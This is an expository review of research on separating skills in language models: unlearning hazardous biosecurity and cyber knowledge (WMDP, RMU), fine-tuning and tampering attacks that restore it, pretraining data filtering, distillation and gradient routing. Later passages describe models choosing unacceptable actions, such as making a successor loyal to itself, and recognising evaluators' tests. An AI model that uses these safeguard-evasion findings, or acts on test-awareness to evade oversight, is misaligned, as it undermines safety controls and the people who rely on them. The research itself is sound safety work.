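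Lesion studies look for these structures by comparing the location of patients' brain damage with their test scores. *Cognition Disconnected* mapped the areas where damage went with poor language, memory, mental speed or visuospatial ability (handling shapes and positions) in 473 patients. Such maps often overlap heavily. Removing the part of each score that reflected g made the four maps significantly more distinct, and some areas linked to one ability became visible only then. Some of this is expected, because scores that no longer have g in common will correlate less, and so will maps made from them. But the maps also differed clearly from the map for g itself, which is harder to explain if the four abilities all depend on the same tissue.

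Damage to some parts of the brain does seem to lower general intelligence. *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence* reviews several studies of this. In a large group of patients with strokes, infections, surgery and head injuries, Gläscher and colleagues linked g to the left frontal pole, at the front of the brain. Another team, studying patients with similar conditions, linked it to nerve fibres much further back, beneath where the left temporal and parietal lobes meet. Older research on wounded veterans also found lower scores on an army intelligence test after injuries in roughly the same region.

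These results suggest that how much an injury impairs other skills depends heavily on where it is, and that the average correlation between tests would predict this poorly. They don't show whether g is a single ability, because a lesion study can't distinguish an area responsible for general intelligence from one that many separate skills happen to use.

### Where the comparison with language models holds

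The statistical part of the human dispute also applies to language models. The factor studies of models compare different models, just as the human studies compare different people, so they have the same difficulty showing what is inside a single model. Llama-2 offers a close parallel to the typists. Programming and general knowledge rise together across models, but when Meta trained Llama-2 further on code, its programming improved and its general knowledge got worse.

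Krakauer lists several causes of these correlations with no counterpart in ordinary intelligence testing. Developers design each model to improve on earlier ones, train nearly all of them on overlapping collections of text, and often work to raise scores on particular benchmarks. Any of these could make skills rise together even if they had little in common internally, so 0.82 is probably a poor estimate of how many elements two skills share. The free share in a real model could be much larger than the table suggests.

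Selective losses in patients with brain injuries show that a general factor doesn't rule out removing one skill, but not that any method will do this in a language model, which is a different kind of system. An injury damages neighbouring tissue, and human skills are at least partly concentrated in particular areas, so an injury can remove one skill and leave others. A language model's weights are not labelled by subject, so changing them may affect unrelated skills.

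Models allow experiments that are impossible with people. For example, nobody can compare Einstein with an otherwise identical Einstein who never learned mathematics, but a developer can make that kind of comparison by changing a copy of a model or by training the model again on different text. Borsboom and colleagues accept that a taller Einstein could have reached higher shelves, because we can make someone effectively taller, for example with platform shoes, and observe the result. Developers can now change a model's skills and observe the result in much the same way.

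Developers can also influence how much the skills overlap. In Thomson's model, p is a fixed property of the mind, but in a language model it presumably depends on what the developer trains the model on and how.

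## Removing hazardous knowledge from a finished model

Unlearning is the closest thing language models have to an injury that removes one skill. The best-known unlearning experiment targeted knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test for such knowledge and a method of unlearning it, called RMU. Models treated with RMU did little better than guessing on the hazardous questions and lost only one or two points on general knowledge. Later studies found that most of the hazardous knowledge was still in the weights.

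### What the questions cover

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark has 3,668 multiple-choice questions with four options each: 1,273 on biosecurity, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemical security. Experts wrote the questions by working out what an attacker would need to know at each stage of an attack. Publishing the most dangerous details would have helped attackers, so the questions cover closely related knowledge, such as facts that an attacker would have to learn first. A model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but a high score doesn't show that a model can combine the facts into a working plan.

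The researchers withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish. One of their models, Zephyr-7B, was about as accurate on these as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning, so the public questions seem to be a reasonable substitute for the withheld ones.

They tried to remove the biology and cyber knowledge but left the chemistry knowledge in, because they doubted that the benefit of removing it would justify the damage to general capabilities.

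### How RMU works

A language model processes text in a series of layers. For each token, each layer passes a long list of numbers, called *activations*, to the next. RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) trains the model to produce useless activations for hazardous text and normal ones for all other text.

The method needs two collections of text, one hazardous and one ordinary. Li and colleagues used the biology papers on which they based their questions, along with passages about hacking, as the hazardous text and Wikipedia articles as the ordinary text. Neither collection includes the test questions.

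Training then reduces a *loss*, a number that measures how far the model is from what the developer wants. The loss has two parts:

forget loss = average of ‖h(t) − c·u‖² over the tokens of hazardous text

retain loss = average of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖² over the tokens of ordinary text

total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

Here h(t) is the list of activations for token t at one chosen layer, and h₀(t) is the same list in the original model. The squared double bars denote squared distance. The direction u is random and stays fixed throughout training, and c sets how large the useless activations should be. The forget loss pulls activations on hazardous text towards the meaningless point c·u, and the retain loss keeps activations on ordinary text where they were. The weight α determines how strictly the retain loss does this.

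Suppose a layer had only two activations, with c·u = (6, 8) and α = 100. A hazardous token gives activations of (1, 2) and an ordinary one gives (2, 1). At the start the forget loss is 5² + 6² = 61 and the retain loss is zero, so the total is 61. A change to the weights that moves the hazardous token to (5, 7) and the ordinary one to (2.1, 1) reduces the total to 2 + 100 × 0.01 = 3. If the same change had moved the ordinary token to (3, 1), the total would have risen to 102, so training would have avoided it.

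The new activations for the hazardous token are also nearly four times as large as the old ones, and their size matters more than their direction. An earlier version of the method steered activations towards those of a novice in the subject, but the researchers found that it worked because it made the activations larger, which makes them hard for later layers to process. RMU changes weights in only three adjacent layers.

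### The loss in neighbouring subjects

The table gives scores in percent before and after RMU for three open models. Guessing would give 25%.

| Test | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biosecurity | 63.7 → 31.2 | 75.3 → 30.7 | 74.8 → 34.0 |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | 44.0 → 28.2 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 |
| General knowledge (all of MMLU) | 58.1 → 57.1 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 68.2 → 67.1 |
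| College biology | 68.1 → 63.2 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 82.6 → 81.3 |
| Virology | 52.4 → 25.9 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |
| College computer science | 50.0 → 49.0 | 63.0 → 57.0 | 64.0 → 67.0 |
| Computer security | 65.0 → 45.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 80.0 → 58.0 |

Scores on the chemical questions, which RMU did not target, hardly changed. Zephyr-7B scored 45.8% before and after, and the largest drop, in Yi-34B, was about three points. Across ordinary models, scores on all three WMDP subjects closely track general capability, yet RMU lowered two of them while barely changing the third. In another test, unlearning physics had little effect on mathematics scores.

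General knowledge fell only slightly overall, but knowledge close to the target fell much more. MMLU covers 57 subjects, so Zephyr-7B's loss of 26.5 points in virology lowers its average by less than half a point. Guessing gives 25% accuracy, and Zephyr-7B lost 84% of its margin above that in hazardous biology and 97% in ordinary virology. In virology, Yi-34B lost all of this margin and Mixtral lost 63%. The three models lost between 40% and 64% of it in computer security but no more than about 11% in college biology.

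Clustered skills would produce this pattern, as in the version of Thomson's model where virology shares most of its elements with biology. But the choice of ordinary text probably contributed too, so a better method might keep more virology. The text was Wikipedia articles on every subject, which give RMU little information about which virology to keep. The researchers had collected harmless biology and computing texts, but RMU worked better without them, apparently because they were so close to the target that they taught the model some of what it was supposed to lose.

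Some loss in neighbouring subjects may be unavoidable, because a model can deduce one fact from others. If it knows that Anna is Ben's mother and that Ben is Carla's father, it can work out that Anna is Carla's grandmother, even after that last fact has been removed. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) tests unlearning on such family relationships, where removing one fact can require removing more than ten others. None of the four unlearning methods tested removed at least 80% of the facts it needed to remove while keeping accuracy on the other facts at 80% or more. Accuracy fell more on the other family relationships than on biographical facts, which are less closely related to the target.

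The damage to general knowledge also depends on the method. Another method, SSD, reduced Zephyr-7B's general knowledge score on MMLU from 58.1% to 40.7% and still left its biosecurity score at 50.2%. MMLU may also miss some of the damage. According to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, words from the hazardous text can act like triggers that make unlearned models answer harmless questions badly.

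### Bringing the knowledge back

Li and colleagues ran two checks that seemed to show the knowledge was gone. They trained linear probes to read the right answers from the unlearned models' activations, but the probes did only slightly better than guessing. They also used an automated search for strings of characters that make a model comply with a harmful request. On the original Yi-34B, the search succeeded in fewer than 50 steps. The unlearned version still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps, though they tried only one request per subject.

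Neither check changes the weights. After the researchers unlearned the cyber knowledge in another model, Mistral-7B, fine-tuning it on the hazardous cyber text restored its WMDP score. They had suspected that RMU might obscure knowledge more than remove it, since RMU changes only three layers.

If a model regains hazardous knowledge after training on the hazardous text, the training may have uncovered knowledge that was still there or simply taught it again. To tell which happened, researchers have to train the model on something that doesn't contain the answers. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) divided the text a model was supposed to forget into two parts that didn't overlap. Training on one part could make the model produce keywords that occurred only in the other. They also took a model unlearned with gradient ascent, a simpler method than RMU, and trained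 it on harmless public text related to 15 WMDP questions. Its average score on the forgotten material rose from 1.27 to 6.2.

Recovering a capability by training on unrelated text is stronger evidence that the knowledge was still in the model, because a model can't learn virology from such text. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, found that this training almost completely restored performance after RMU and after LLMU, another unlearning method. Even without training, showing the model five worked examples or rewording a question in simple ways could raise accuracy more than tenfold. Accuracy must have been below 10% for that to happen, while guessing among four options would give about 25%, so the models had presumably stopped giving usable answers rather than lost the knowledge. The survey on cyber defence describes an experiment in which fine-tuning an RMU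 model on only 10 unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous capability. Another intervention, which cancelled certain directions in the activations without changing the weights, returned the biosecurity score to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning.

Results with unrelated text vary. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports that a few samples on the forgotten subject, or related to it, fully restored the knowledge, but unrelated samples did not. That study tested variants of RMU, some of which may resist unrelated training better than the original. For three other methods, *BLUR* (2025) found that almost any text helped restore the knowledge, and closely related text helped more.

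Yet *Beyond Forgetting* also contains some of the clearest evidence that the knowledge was hidden. Fine-tuning a model on biology material it had been trained to forget restored its knowledge of cyberattacks, and vice versa. Biology papers don't teach cyberattacks, so the unlearning had most likely disrupted access to both subjects in much the same way, and training on either one removed the disruption.

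Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, measured recovery against a baseline. They gave an unlearned model and the original the same retraining, tested both on the same questions, and divided the first accuracy by the second. For facts learned in pretraining, this *recovery rate* was above 88%. If the original scored 60% after retraining, the unlearned model would score at least 53%. (A model that had lost everything would still have a recovery rate of about 42% here, because it could guess a quarter of the answers.)

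Retraining still brought the knowledge back after more aggressive unlearning that allowed large losses in other subjects. A developer who accepts such losses does not necessarily remove the knowledge more completely.

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) found similar results in a wider comparison of unlearning methods, *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. Attacks succeeded against every tested method for suppressing biological knowledge, and fine-tuning attacks were especially effective.

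Li and colleagues had in mind companies that keep their models' weights private and can make a model unlearn a subject immediately before release. But a company that lets customers fine-tune its model would have to repeat the unlearning after each customer's training. The company's own further training on programming or mathematics might also bring the hazardous knowledge back, so unlearning has to be the last step in training every new version.

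### Low side cost without any removal

Newer methods do better on the same tests. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports lower WMDP scores than RMU, with slightly better general knowledge, on two small models. One of them, Zephyr-7B, dates from 2023 and is far weaker than current frontier models.

The most telling of the newer results comes from a method that doesn't change the weights at all. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a way to redirect activations while the model is running. On the same model, the results look very much like RMU's:

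| Method, on Zephyr-7B | Weights changed | WMDP, cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | In three layers | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Redirecting activations | None | 43.1 → 26.5 | 58.9 → 58.1 |

Redirection leaves the weights unchanged, so all the knowledge is still in them, yet performance on other skills falls by less than one point. A small loss on other skills is therefore weak evidence that a skill is separable from the rest. It shows that the model distinguishes hazardous text from ordinary text well enough for a developer to block only the hazardous text. Even if virology and general biology depended on exactly the same weights, a developer could block questions about virology and still allow other biology questions.

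These results leave open whether hazardous knowledge can be removed separately. Most of these methods hid the knowledge, so the results don't show what would happen to other skills if it were gone. The large losses in virology are equally hard to interpret, since an overly broad block would also cause them.

Without a relearning test, measuring the damage to other skills doesn't help much in judging whether the skills are connected inside the model. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) concludes that a model can do well on ordinary test questions even when a deliberate attempt can still recover its knowledge. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) treats removing the skill and resisting its return as one problem.

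### Training a fresh copy on the outputs

One answer is to transfer the wanted skills, but not the hidden one, to a new network. *Distillation* trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) first used distillation to show how little a model's outputs reveal about what its weights contain.

They trained one model with 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a second on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one in both languages until their outputs were almost identical. Next, they trained both models on Korean for up to 500 steps, or about eight million tokens, using whichever learning rate taught it fastest. The formerly bilingual model learned Korean much faster than the English-only one. A third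 model, which started from random weights and imitated the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model.

When a model already has the unwanted skill, there is no English-only teacher to use, so the researchers next used a model that had undergone unlearning as the teacher. The student again relearned the skill much more slowly than its teacher, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. A hidden skill has little effect on the teacher's outputs, so the student gets little chance to learn it.

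The student inherits the damage that unlearning did to the teacher's other skills. In a model with 300 million parameters, the best unlearning method reduced accuracy on multiplication and division from 87% to 1%, and on addition and subtraction from 88% to 80%. RMU left accuracy on addition and subtraction at 62%, and distillation from the RMU-trained teacher was less successful.

Training a student from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it:

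new weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

This α is unrelated to the one in RMU. It sets how much of the old network to destroy, and β sets the amount of noise. The damaged model then learns from the outputs of the undamaged one until it recovers the wanted skills. With more damage, the removed knowledge is slower to relearn, but the repair takes longer. At the strongest setting, the result was as resistant to relearning as a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and used 60% to 80% of the compute.

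That comparison leaves out the original training run. With it included, the developer pays for 1.6 to 1.8 runs in total, assuming both full runs cost about the same. Filtering from the beginning would take only one run, but it would require labelling all the training text, whereas this method needs labels for only 0.01% of it. A company that already plans to distil a large model into a cheaper one can unlearn first at little extra cost, though this protects only the cheaper model.

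The evidence on weapons knowledge is weaker. For WMDP, the researchers used Gemma-2-2B, a model with about two billion parameters, and shrank its weights by a quarter without adding noise. Relearning was slower in both biology and cybersecurity under seven kinds of retraining. But the model scored 4.88% lower on MMLU on average, and some other methods did at least as well at balancing durable removal against general knowledge. When the weights were damaged more, with α at 0.6, the model did not recover, and its MMLU accuracy stayed at 25%, the level of guessing, compared with 55% originally.

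Lee and colleagues attribute the loss to insufficient repair. Their budget covered 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the two trillion that Gemma originally learned from. In the small experiments, repairing that much damage took about 20% of the original text for arithmetic and 35% for languages. For Gemma, those shares would be 400 and 700 billion tokens, more than a thousand times as many as the team used. Large developers could pay for that much training, and it may well eliminate most of the loss.

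Even if the removal were durable, it would still be unclear how much legitimate virology the model retains. Lee and colleagues measured retained capabilities on a sample from across MMLU, where a collapse in one subject would barely change the overall score.

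## Leaving a subject out of the training data

Unlearning has to undo something a model has already learned, and most methods only hide it. Data filtering avoids this problem because a model that never read about a subject has no hidden knowledge of it to recover. The experiments are expensive, since researchers have to train one model on all the text and another on the filtered text. But the example of skills A and B requires such a pair of models, identical except for the training withheld from one of them.

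Three studies made this comparison. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) left out text related to biological weapons. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) left out text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) left out medicine. Rathi and Radford chose it as a harmless stand-in because they couldn't afford to train models large enough to show any dangerous abilities.

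### Choosing what to remove

O'Brien and colleagues needed a filter that could process hundreds of millions of documents with little compute. They used a language model to extract key terms from the 24,453 biology documents that accompany the WMDP questions, producing a blocklist of about 6,000 terms, according to EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* blog post. About 92% of the training documents passed the blocklist check. A small classifier, trained partly on expert-labelled documents, could then identify the harmless documents among the remaining 8% so that they could be kept. Filtering used less than 1% as much compute as training.

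The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed everything the blocklist caught. A milder version used the classifier for the last 50 billion tokens of training, where it removed about 5% of the documents instead of 9%. Every model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens, with extra text replacing what the filter removed.

Chen and colleagues compared six ways of scoring documents. The most accurate was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a written definition of harmful content, but running it over all the training text would have cost too much. They instead fine-tuned a much smaller model, which did almost as well on their test documents, with an F1 score of 0.94 compared with Sonnet's 0.96 (a score of 1 means that a classifier flags every harmful document and no others). When they added the Sonnet classifier as a second step, the filter stopped working, and the resulting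 model did slightly better on weapons questions than a model trained on all the text. Chen and colleagues suspect this happened because the test documents, which Claude had written, were too different from real training text.

Rathi and Radford filtered single tokens as well as whole documents. Useful information about a subject often appears in documents about something else. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some basic French, apparently from short phrases quoted in its English training documents. A document filter has to keep or discard each of those documents whole. A token filter for medical content could hide the sentence about a player's knee operation from a football article and keep the match report.

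Their classifier uses the words on both sides of each token, because "virus" might refer to a disease or to a computer program. They tried two treatments for the tokens it labelled medical. In *loss masking*, the tokens stay in the model's input, but the model is not trained to predict them. In *removal*, a placeholder also replaces the tokens in the input.

### What the rest of the model loses

A filter's side effects matter little unless it lowers the targeted capability, and the usual test for weapons knowledge is easy to game. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the WMDP biology questions, where random guessing scores 25%. Their unfiltered model scored only about 50%. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a second format, in which the model rates each answer without seeing the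 others. In this format, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice questions, they did worse than the unfiltered model but better than models treated with *circuit breaking*, an unlearning method that scrambles a model's activations on hazardous text.

They observed no loss in subjects other than biology, in physical common sense or in reading comprehension. The effect on legitimate virology is harder to assess, because they left virology and medical genetics out of their tests of retained capabilities on the grounds that both overlap heavily with the weapons questions. RMU did some of its worst damage in virology. A filter that removes any document with two blocklisted terms probably removes a lot of ordinary virology too.

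Anthropic's filter lowered accuracy on the WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so the margin over chance fell by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. Chen and colleagues found no significant drop in general knowledge, programming or prose. Stricter filtering mainly harmed performance in ordinary chemistry and biology, but they chose a threshold at which that loss was not significant either. The filter had a small effect on a model that knew little about the subject to begin with, so the result is weak evidence of how much other abilities would suffer if most of the knowledge were removed.

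Rathi and Radford's filters were far more thorough. Their largest filtered models, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored close to chance on questions from Indian and American medical exams. On common health questions, the token-filtered models' answers were at least ten times less correct than the unfiltered model's (the paper gives both 10 and 20). One answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

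The unintended damage was mostly to biology. Token filtering slightly lowered biology scores and had no effect on other sciences or the humanities. In a separate test with models of 521 million parameters, Rathi and Radford varied how much text each filter removed, from 3% to 50% of all tokens. For the same damage to medicine, token filtering always damaged biology less than document filtering did. A more precise filter can therefore avoid part of the damage to neighbouring subjects.

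Filtering might also make a model harder to control, since a model trained without a subject might not recognise questions about it that it should refuse. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their models to refuse medical questions and answer everything else. The model trained with token removal refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model and rarely refused other questions. The document-filtered model refused harmless requests almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think refusal was easy for the token-filtered model because it only had to distinguish familiar text from unfamiliar text. That model was poor at distinguishing one medical field from another, so a developer could not easily train it to refuse questions about infectious disease but answer those about neurology.

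### Reading a compute slowdown

Rathi and Radford express the effect on medicine as a *compute slowdown*. Suppose that a filtered model, trained with compute C, predicts medical text as well as an unfiltered model trained with a smaller amount, C′. Then

compute slowdown = C / C′

For the 1.8-billion-parameter models, the slowdown was about 30 with document filtering and more than 7,000 with token removal. We can convert these slowdowns to model sizes because Rathi and Radford gave larger models proportionally more text, so compute grew with the square of the number of parameters. A slowdown of 30 corresponds to a model about 5.5 (√30) times smaller, so the document-filtered model predicts medical text about as well as an ordinary model with 330 million parameters.

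| Filter | Compute slowdown | Equally good unfiltered model | Delay if compute grows fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole documents | about 30 | 330 million parameters | 2.1 years |
| Single tokens, removed | over 7,000 | 21 million parameters | 5.5 years |

The last column uses an invented growth rate to show how a slowdown becomes a delay (log 30 / log 5 is 2.1). The smallest model in the study had 61 million parameters, and no unfiltered model was as bad at medicine as the token-filtered one. The 7,000 in the second row therefore seems to depend on extending a fitted line well past the smallest model, and it is safer to read it as "very large".

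A slowdown also makes modest differences in prediction error look large, because prediction improves slowly with compute. If every tenfold increase in compute lowered the error by 10%, a 30-fold slowdown would mean an error 17% higher than the unfiltered model's, and a 7,000-fold slowdown would mean an error 50% higher. The slowdown doesn't measure the compute an attacker needs either, because an attacker who has the filtered model can train it on medicine alone, without repeating its general training.

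### Whether larger models pick the subject up anyway

With both kinds of filter, the slowdown grew as models got larger. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found the same trend in models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters after filtering out nuclear physics, cybersecurity papers and Lisp code. The gap on retained text stayed small. They suggest that small models mostly learn grammar and other general patterns, which they can get from any text, while larger models learn more that is specific to a subject, which they can't get once that subject is filtered out.

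This is encouraging for decoupling, but the target capability can still improve while the gap grows. A filtered model trained with compute C performs on the target like an unfiltered one trained with C divided by the slowdown. Suppose compute rises 100-fold and the slowdown rises from 10 to 200. The equivalent compute then goes from C/10 to 100C/200, or C/2, a fivefold increase. The target would stop improving only if the slowdown grew as fast as compute. Rathi and Radford's larger filtered models still predicted medical text better than their smaller ones, but they improved more slowly with scale than unfiltered models did.

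*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) measures spillover more directly, using models that learn from sequences of amino acids much as language models learn from text. The researchers trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins, then tested how well each model's predictions of mutations' effects agreed with laboratory rankings. From the smallest model to the largest, the rank correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 when the training data included viral proteins and by 0.071 when it didn't. So about 36% of the improvement occurred without any viral training data, though the uncertainty is wide (13% to 60%). For other proteins, the models trained without viral data improved as much as those trained with it.

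The average hides large differences between virus families. In the largest model, filtering reduced the correlation by 0.342 for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, but by only 0.018 for the family that includes influenza. In a related test, filtering reduced performance most on the families that the unfiltered model had learned best. A developer worried about one virus would need to test the model on that virus, because the overall score could fall a lot while the score for that virus hardly changes.

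A model can also learn a removed subject from text that the filter misses. Roland and colleagues tested filtering when only half the training text had labels, which left the other half unfiltered. The filtered models then did as well on the removed subjects as an ordinary model that had completed 85% of its training. Rathi and Radford found that even a small increase in labelling errors made filtering much less effective, although a stricter threshold could compensate, with some loss of performance on other subjects. They also warn that the trend with model size might reverse, because a very capable model might learn a dangerous subject from a handful of examples.

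Neither O'Brien and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues tested how the effect of filtering changes with model size, so their results don't show how much a larger model would learn about the filtered subject. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, which are much smaller than frontier models. Chen and colleagues describe the size of theirs only as "medium".

### How much training restores the subject

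O'Brien and colleagues tested durability with an unusually long attack, fine-tuning the filtered models on the 24,453 hazardous documents for about 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. The models resisted throughout, whereas earlier safeguards usually failed within a few hundred steps.

They also fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text. Scores on weapons questions did not change in the filtered models but rose quickly in the models treated with circuit breaking. Since unrelated text can uncover hidden knowledge but not teach it, this is good evidence that the filtered models lacked it.

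Leaving a subject out of the training data is still a weak obstacle for someone with the right documents. The 305 million tokens are about 0.06% of the original training text. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that the computing for one such attack would cost less than $100. Restoring performance on viral proteins in their own largest model cost $47 to $79.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that the documents are the expensive part. The WMDP questions and text collections cost more than $200,000 to develop, even though they cover only relatively harmless material. Dangerous instructions would be harder to collect. This seems right for virology, at least for attackers who aren't experts. The argument would not apply to a subject such as medicine, where anyone can download the textbooks.

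In Rathi and Radford's experiment, the 1.8-billion-parameter model with token removal needed 13 times as much medical text as a model treated with RMU to catch up with the unfiltered model. The model with loss masking needed three times as much, and the one with document filtering only 1.5 times as much. O'Brien and colleagues found a far larger advantage, more than tenfold, for document filtering over circuit breaking. The two experiments used different subjects and unlearning methods. O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist also erred on the side of removing too much, so it probably left less of the subject behind. Chen and colleagues did not test durability but recommend that others do.

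The evidence on model size is mixed too. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed a smaller share of their original compute to recover, while Maiwald and colleagues found that larger protein models needed a larger share of their original training data. The two shares aren't directly comparable, though, because Maiwald and colleagues trained every size on the same amount of data, while Rathi and Radford gave larger models more.

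A higher score after fine-tuning may also overstate what a model has learned. O'Brien and colleagues tried training filtered models on deliberately false biology, hoping to make the real subject harder to learn. This training often raised the models' scores on the weapons questions. False documents can't teach true facts, so the researchers suspect the models had got better at guessing from biology vocabulary.

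Durability matters most for models with open weights. OpenAI wrote in the model card for its 2025 open-weight model that it had filtered out hazardous biosecurity knowledge, Fortune (2025) reported. Stella Biderman, one of O'Brien's co-authors, told the magazine that AI companies reveal very little about this work. Outsiders can't measure the filter's effect without a matching unfiltered model.

### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

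A model can read and apply facts in its prompt even if they were left out of its training data. O'Brien and colleagues took 1,000 abstracts of biology papers and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a question about each that a non-expert could answer only with the abstract at hand. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract.

This would be easy to exploit, because many current systems can search the web. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the same search engine could find the information without the model, so the model adds little. That is reasonable for one fact in one abstract, but a stronger model could also find twenty papers its user would not understand, reconcile them and explain what to do.

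Circuit breaking makes it harder for a model to use hazardous material in its prompt, so it complements filtering. But every combination the researchers tried failed when an attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the relevant text. In a later forum post, O'Brien, who led the filtering work, argued that filtering may protect open-weight models for a while but won't keep protecting them as they become more capable.

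The same weakness can be useful when a model stays on its developer's servers. The developer could filter hazardous biology out of the training data and keep it in a separate database, which the model could consult only when working for approved researchers. Those researchers would regain much of the lost knowledge, and the side effects would mainly affect everyone else.

### Withholding facts and withholding a skill

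All three studies removed subjects that consist largely of facts. O'Brien and colleagues think this is why filtering worked. Precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of the training documents, so removing those documents removes the knowledge. Filtering has been less reliable against toxic language and willingness to help with harmful requests, which don't depend on any particular facts. Similarly, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, filtering seems to work better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

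Reasoning and planning are a harder case than either, because text on nearly every subject involves them. Suppose all documents give equal practice in reasoning. A filter that removed 8% of them without replacement would then remove 8% of the practice, a compute slowdown of about 1.09 times. To slow reasoning by a factor of 30, as document filtering did for medicine, a developer would have to discard 97% of the text and lose almost everything else the model would have learned.

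Some skills combine something like a general skill with knowledge of special facts, and the protein models suggest that filtering can harm the general part less. Filtering out viral proteins did less harm to predictions of whether a mutated viral protein stays stable than to predictions of how well it works for the virus. Stability presumably follows physical rules that a model can learn from any protein, while success as a virus depends more on details found only in viruses.

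In the closest tests on language models, Roland and colleagues removed Lisp code and cybersecurity papers from the training text. Their models became worse at predicting such text, but this does not show whether they became worse at writing working programs or finding flaws in them. The training text still contained other programming languages, which might teach much of what a Lisp programmer needs. In a note on that work, Anthropic cautions that some dangerous capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists a related unresolved question: when can models learn a dangerous capability from harmless text that passes the filter?

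However, a filter can sometimes work without removing the reasoning. Answering a medical exam question takes both clinical reasoning and medical facts, and Rathi and Radford's models failed without the facts. Many weapons tasks probably also need both, so withholding the facts could block them even in a model that reasons well, unless someone supplies the facts in the prompt. Rathi and Radford add that their classifier looked for tokens about medicine, when ideally it would have looked for tokens that make a model better at medicine. For example, a general lesson in diagnosing faults might make a model better at medicine without mentioning medicine.

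*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing this on a model's knowledge of itself. It used a blocklist to remove discussion of AI systems, including fictional ones such as HAL 9000. The filter affected about 9% of the training documents. The paper compared the resulting 6.9-billion-parameter model with the unfiltered one from O'Brien and colleagues. Each model chose between an acceptable and an unacceptable action in thousands of short scenarios, such as whether to make a successor loyal to itself or to its developers. The filtered model chose the unacceptable action 31% of the time, compared with 45% for the unfiltered one.

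Filtering had little effect on general performance. After further training to follow instructions, the average score on seven ordinary benchmarks was 0.48 with filtering and 0.49 without. The 2023 essay that proposed removing such documents raised the concern that they might be unusually valuable training material. This result makes that less likely, at least for models of this size. But Tice and colleagues measured what a model tends to choose, not whether it can recognise that it is in training or being tested, which is what the proposal was meant to prevent. Adding stories about well-behaved AI systems worked better than filtering, reducing the rate to 9%.

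Chen and colleagues suggest removing papers that describe effective ways for an AI system to deceive people or sabotage their work. Rathi and Radford suggest filtering out material on how developers test and monitor models, which could deprive a model of useful facts, such as how evaluators usually build a trap. But recognising a test also depends partly on reasoning about the prompt, which always contains the test. A filtered model that could answer biology questions from an abstract might also notice, without having read anything about AI safety, that a scenario is oddly convenient or that a company's files look invented.

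To delay such a skill, a developer may have to withhold practice tasks instead of text, as Anthropic did when it left cybersecurity tasks out of the training of some Claude Opus models.

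## Confining a skill to a removable part of the network

Every filter misses some of the text on its subject, and the model learns from what gets through. With *gradient routing*, the developer trains the model on all the text but steers what it learns about the target subject into a designated part of the network, then deletes that part after training. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method.

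### Choosing which weights learn from which text

When a network predicts a token badly, training computes a *gradient*, which gives the direction and size of the change in each weight that would reduce the error. Normally every weight then moves a little. In gradient routing, the developer multiplies the gradient by a mask m that depends on the text:

change in a weight = −(learning rate) × m × (gradient for that weight)

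If m is 1, the weight learns from the example as usual, and if m is 0, it learns nothing. The whole network still helps to make the prediction. (The formula is slightly simplified, because Cloud and colleagues masked the signals between neurons instead of individual weights.)

To remove a subject from a language model, some researchers first add neurons with random weights to some layers. They then train the model from scratch so that, in those layers, tokens on the target subject mainly update the new neurons. Finally, they delete the new neurons and briefly fine-tune the rest of the model on ordinary text to repair the damage.

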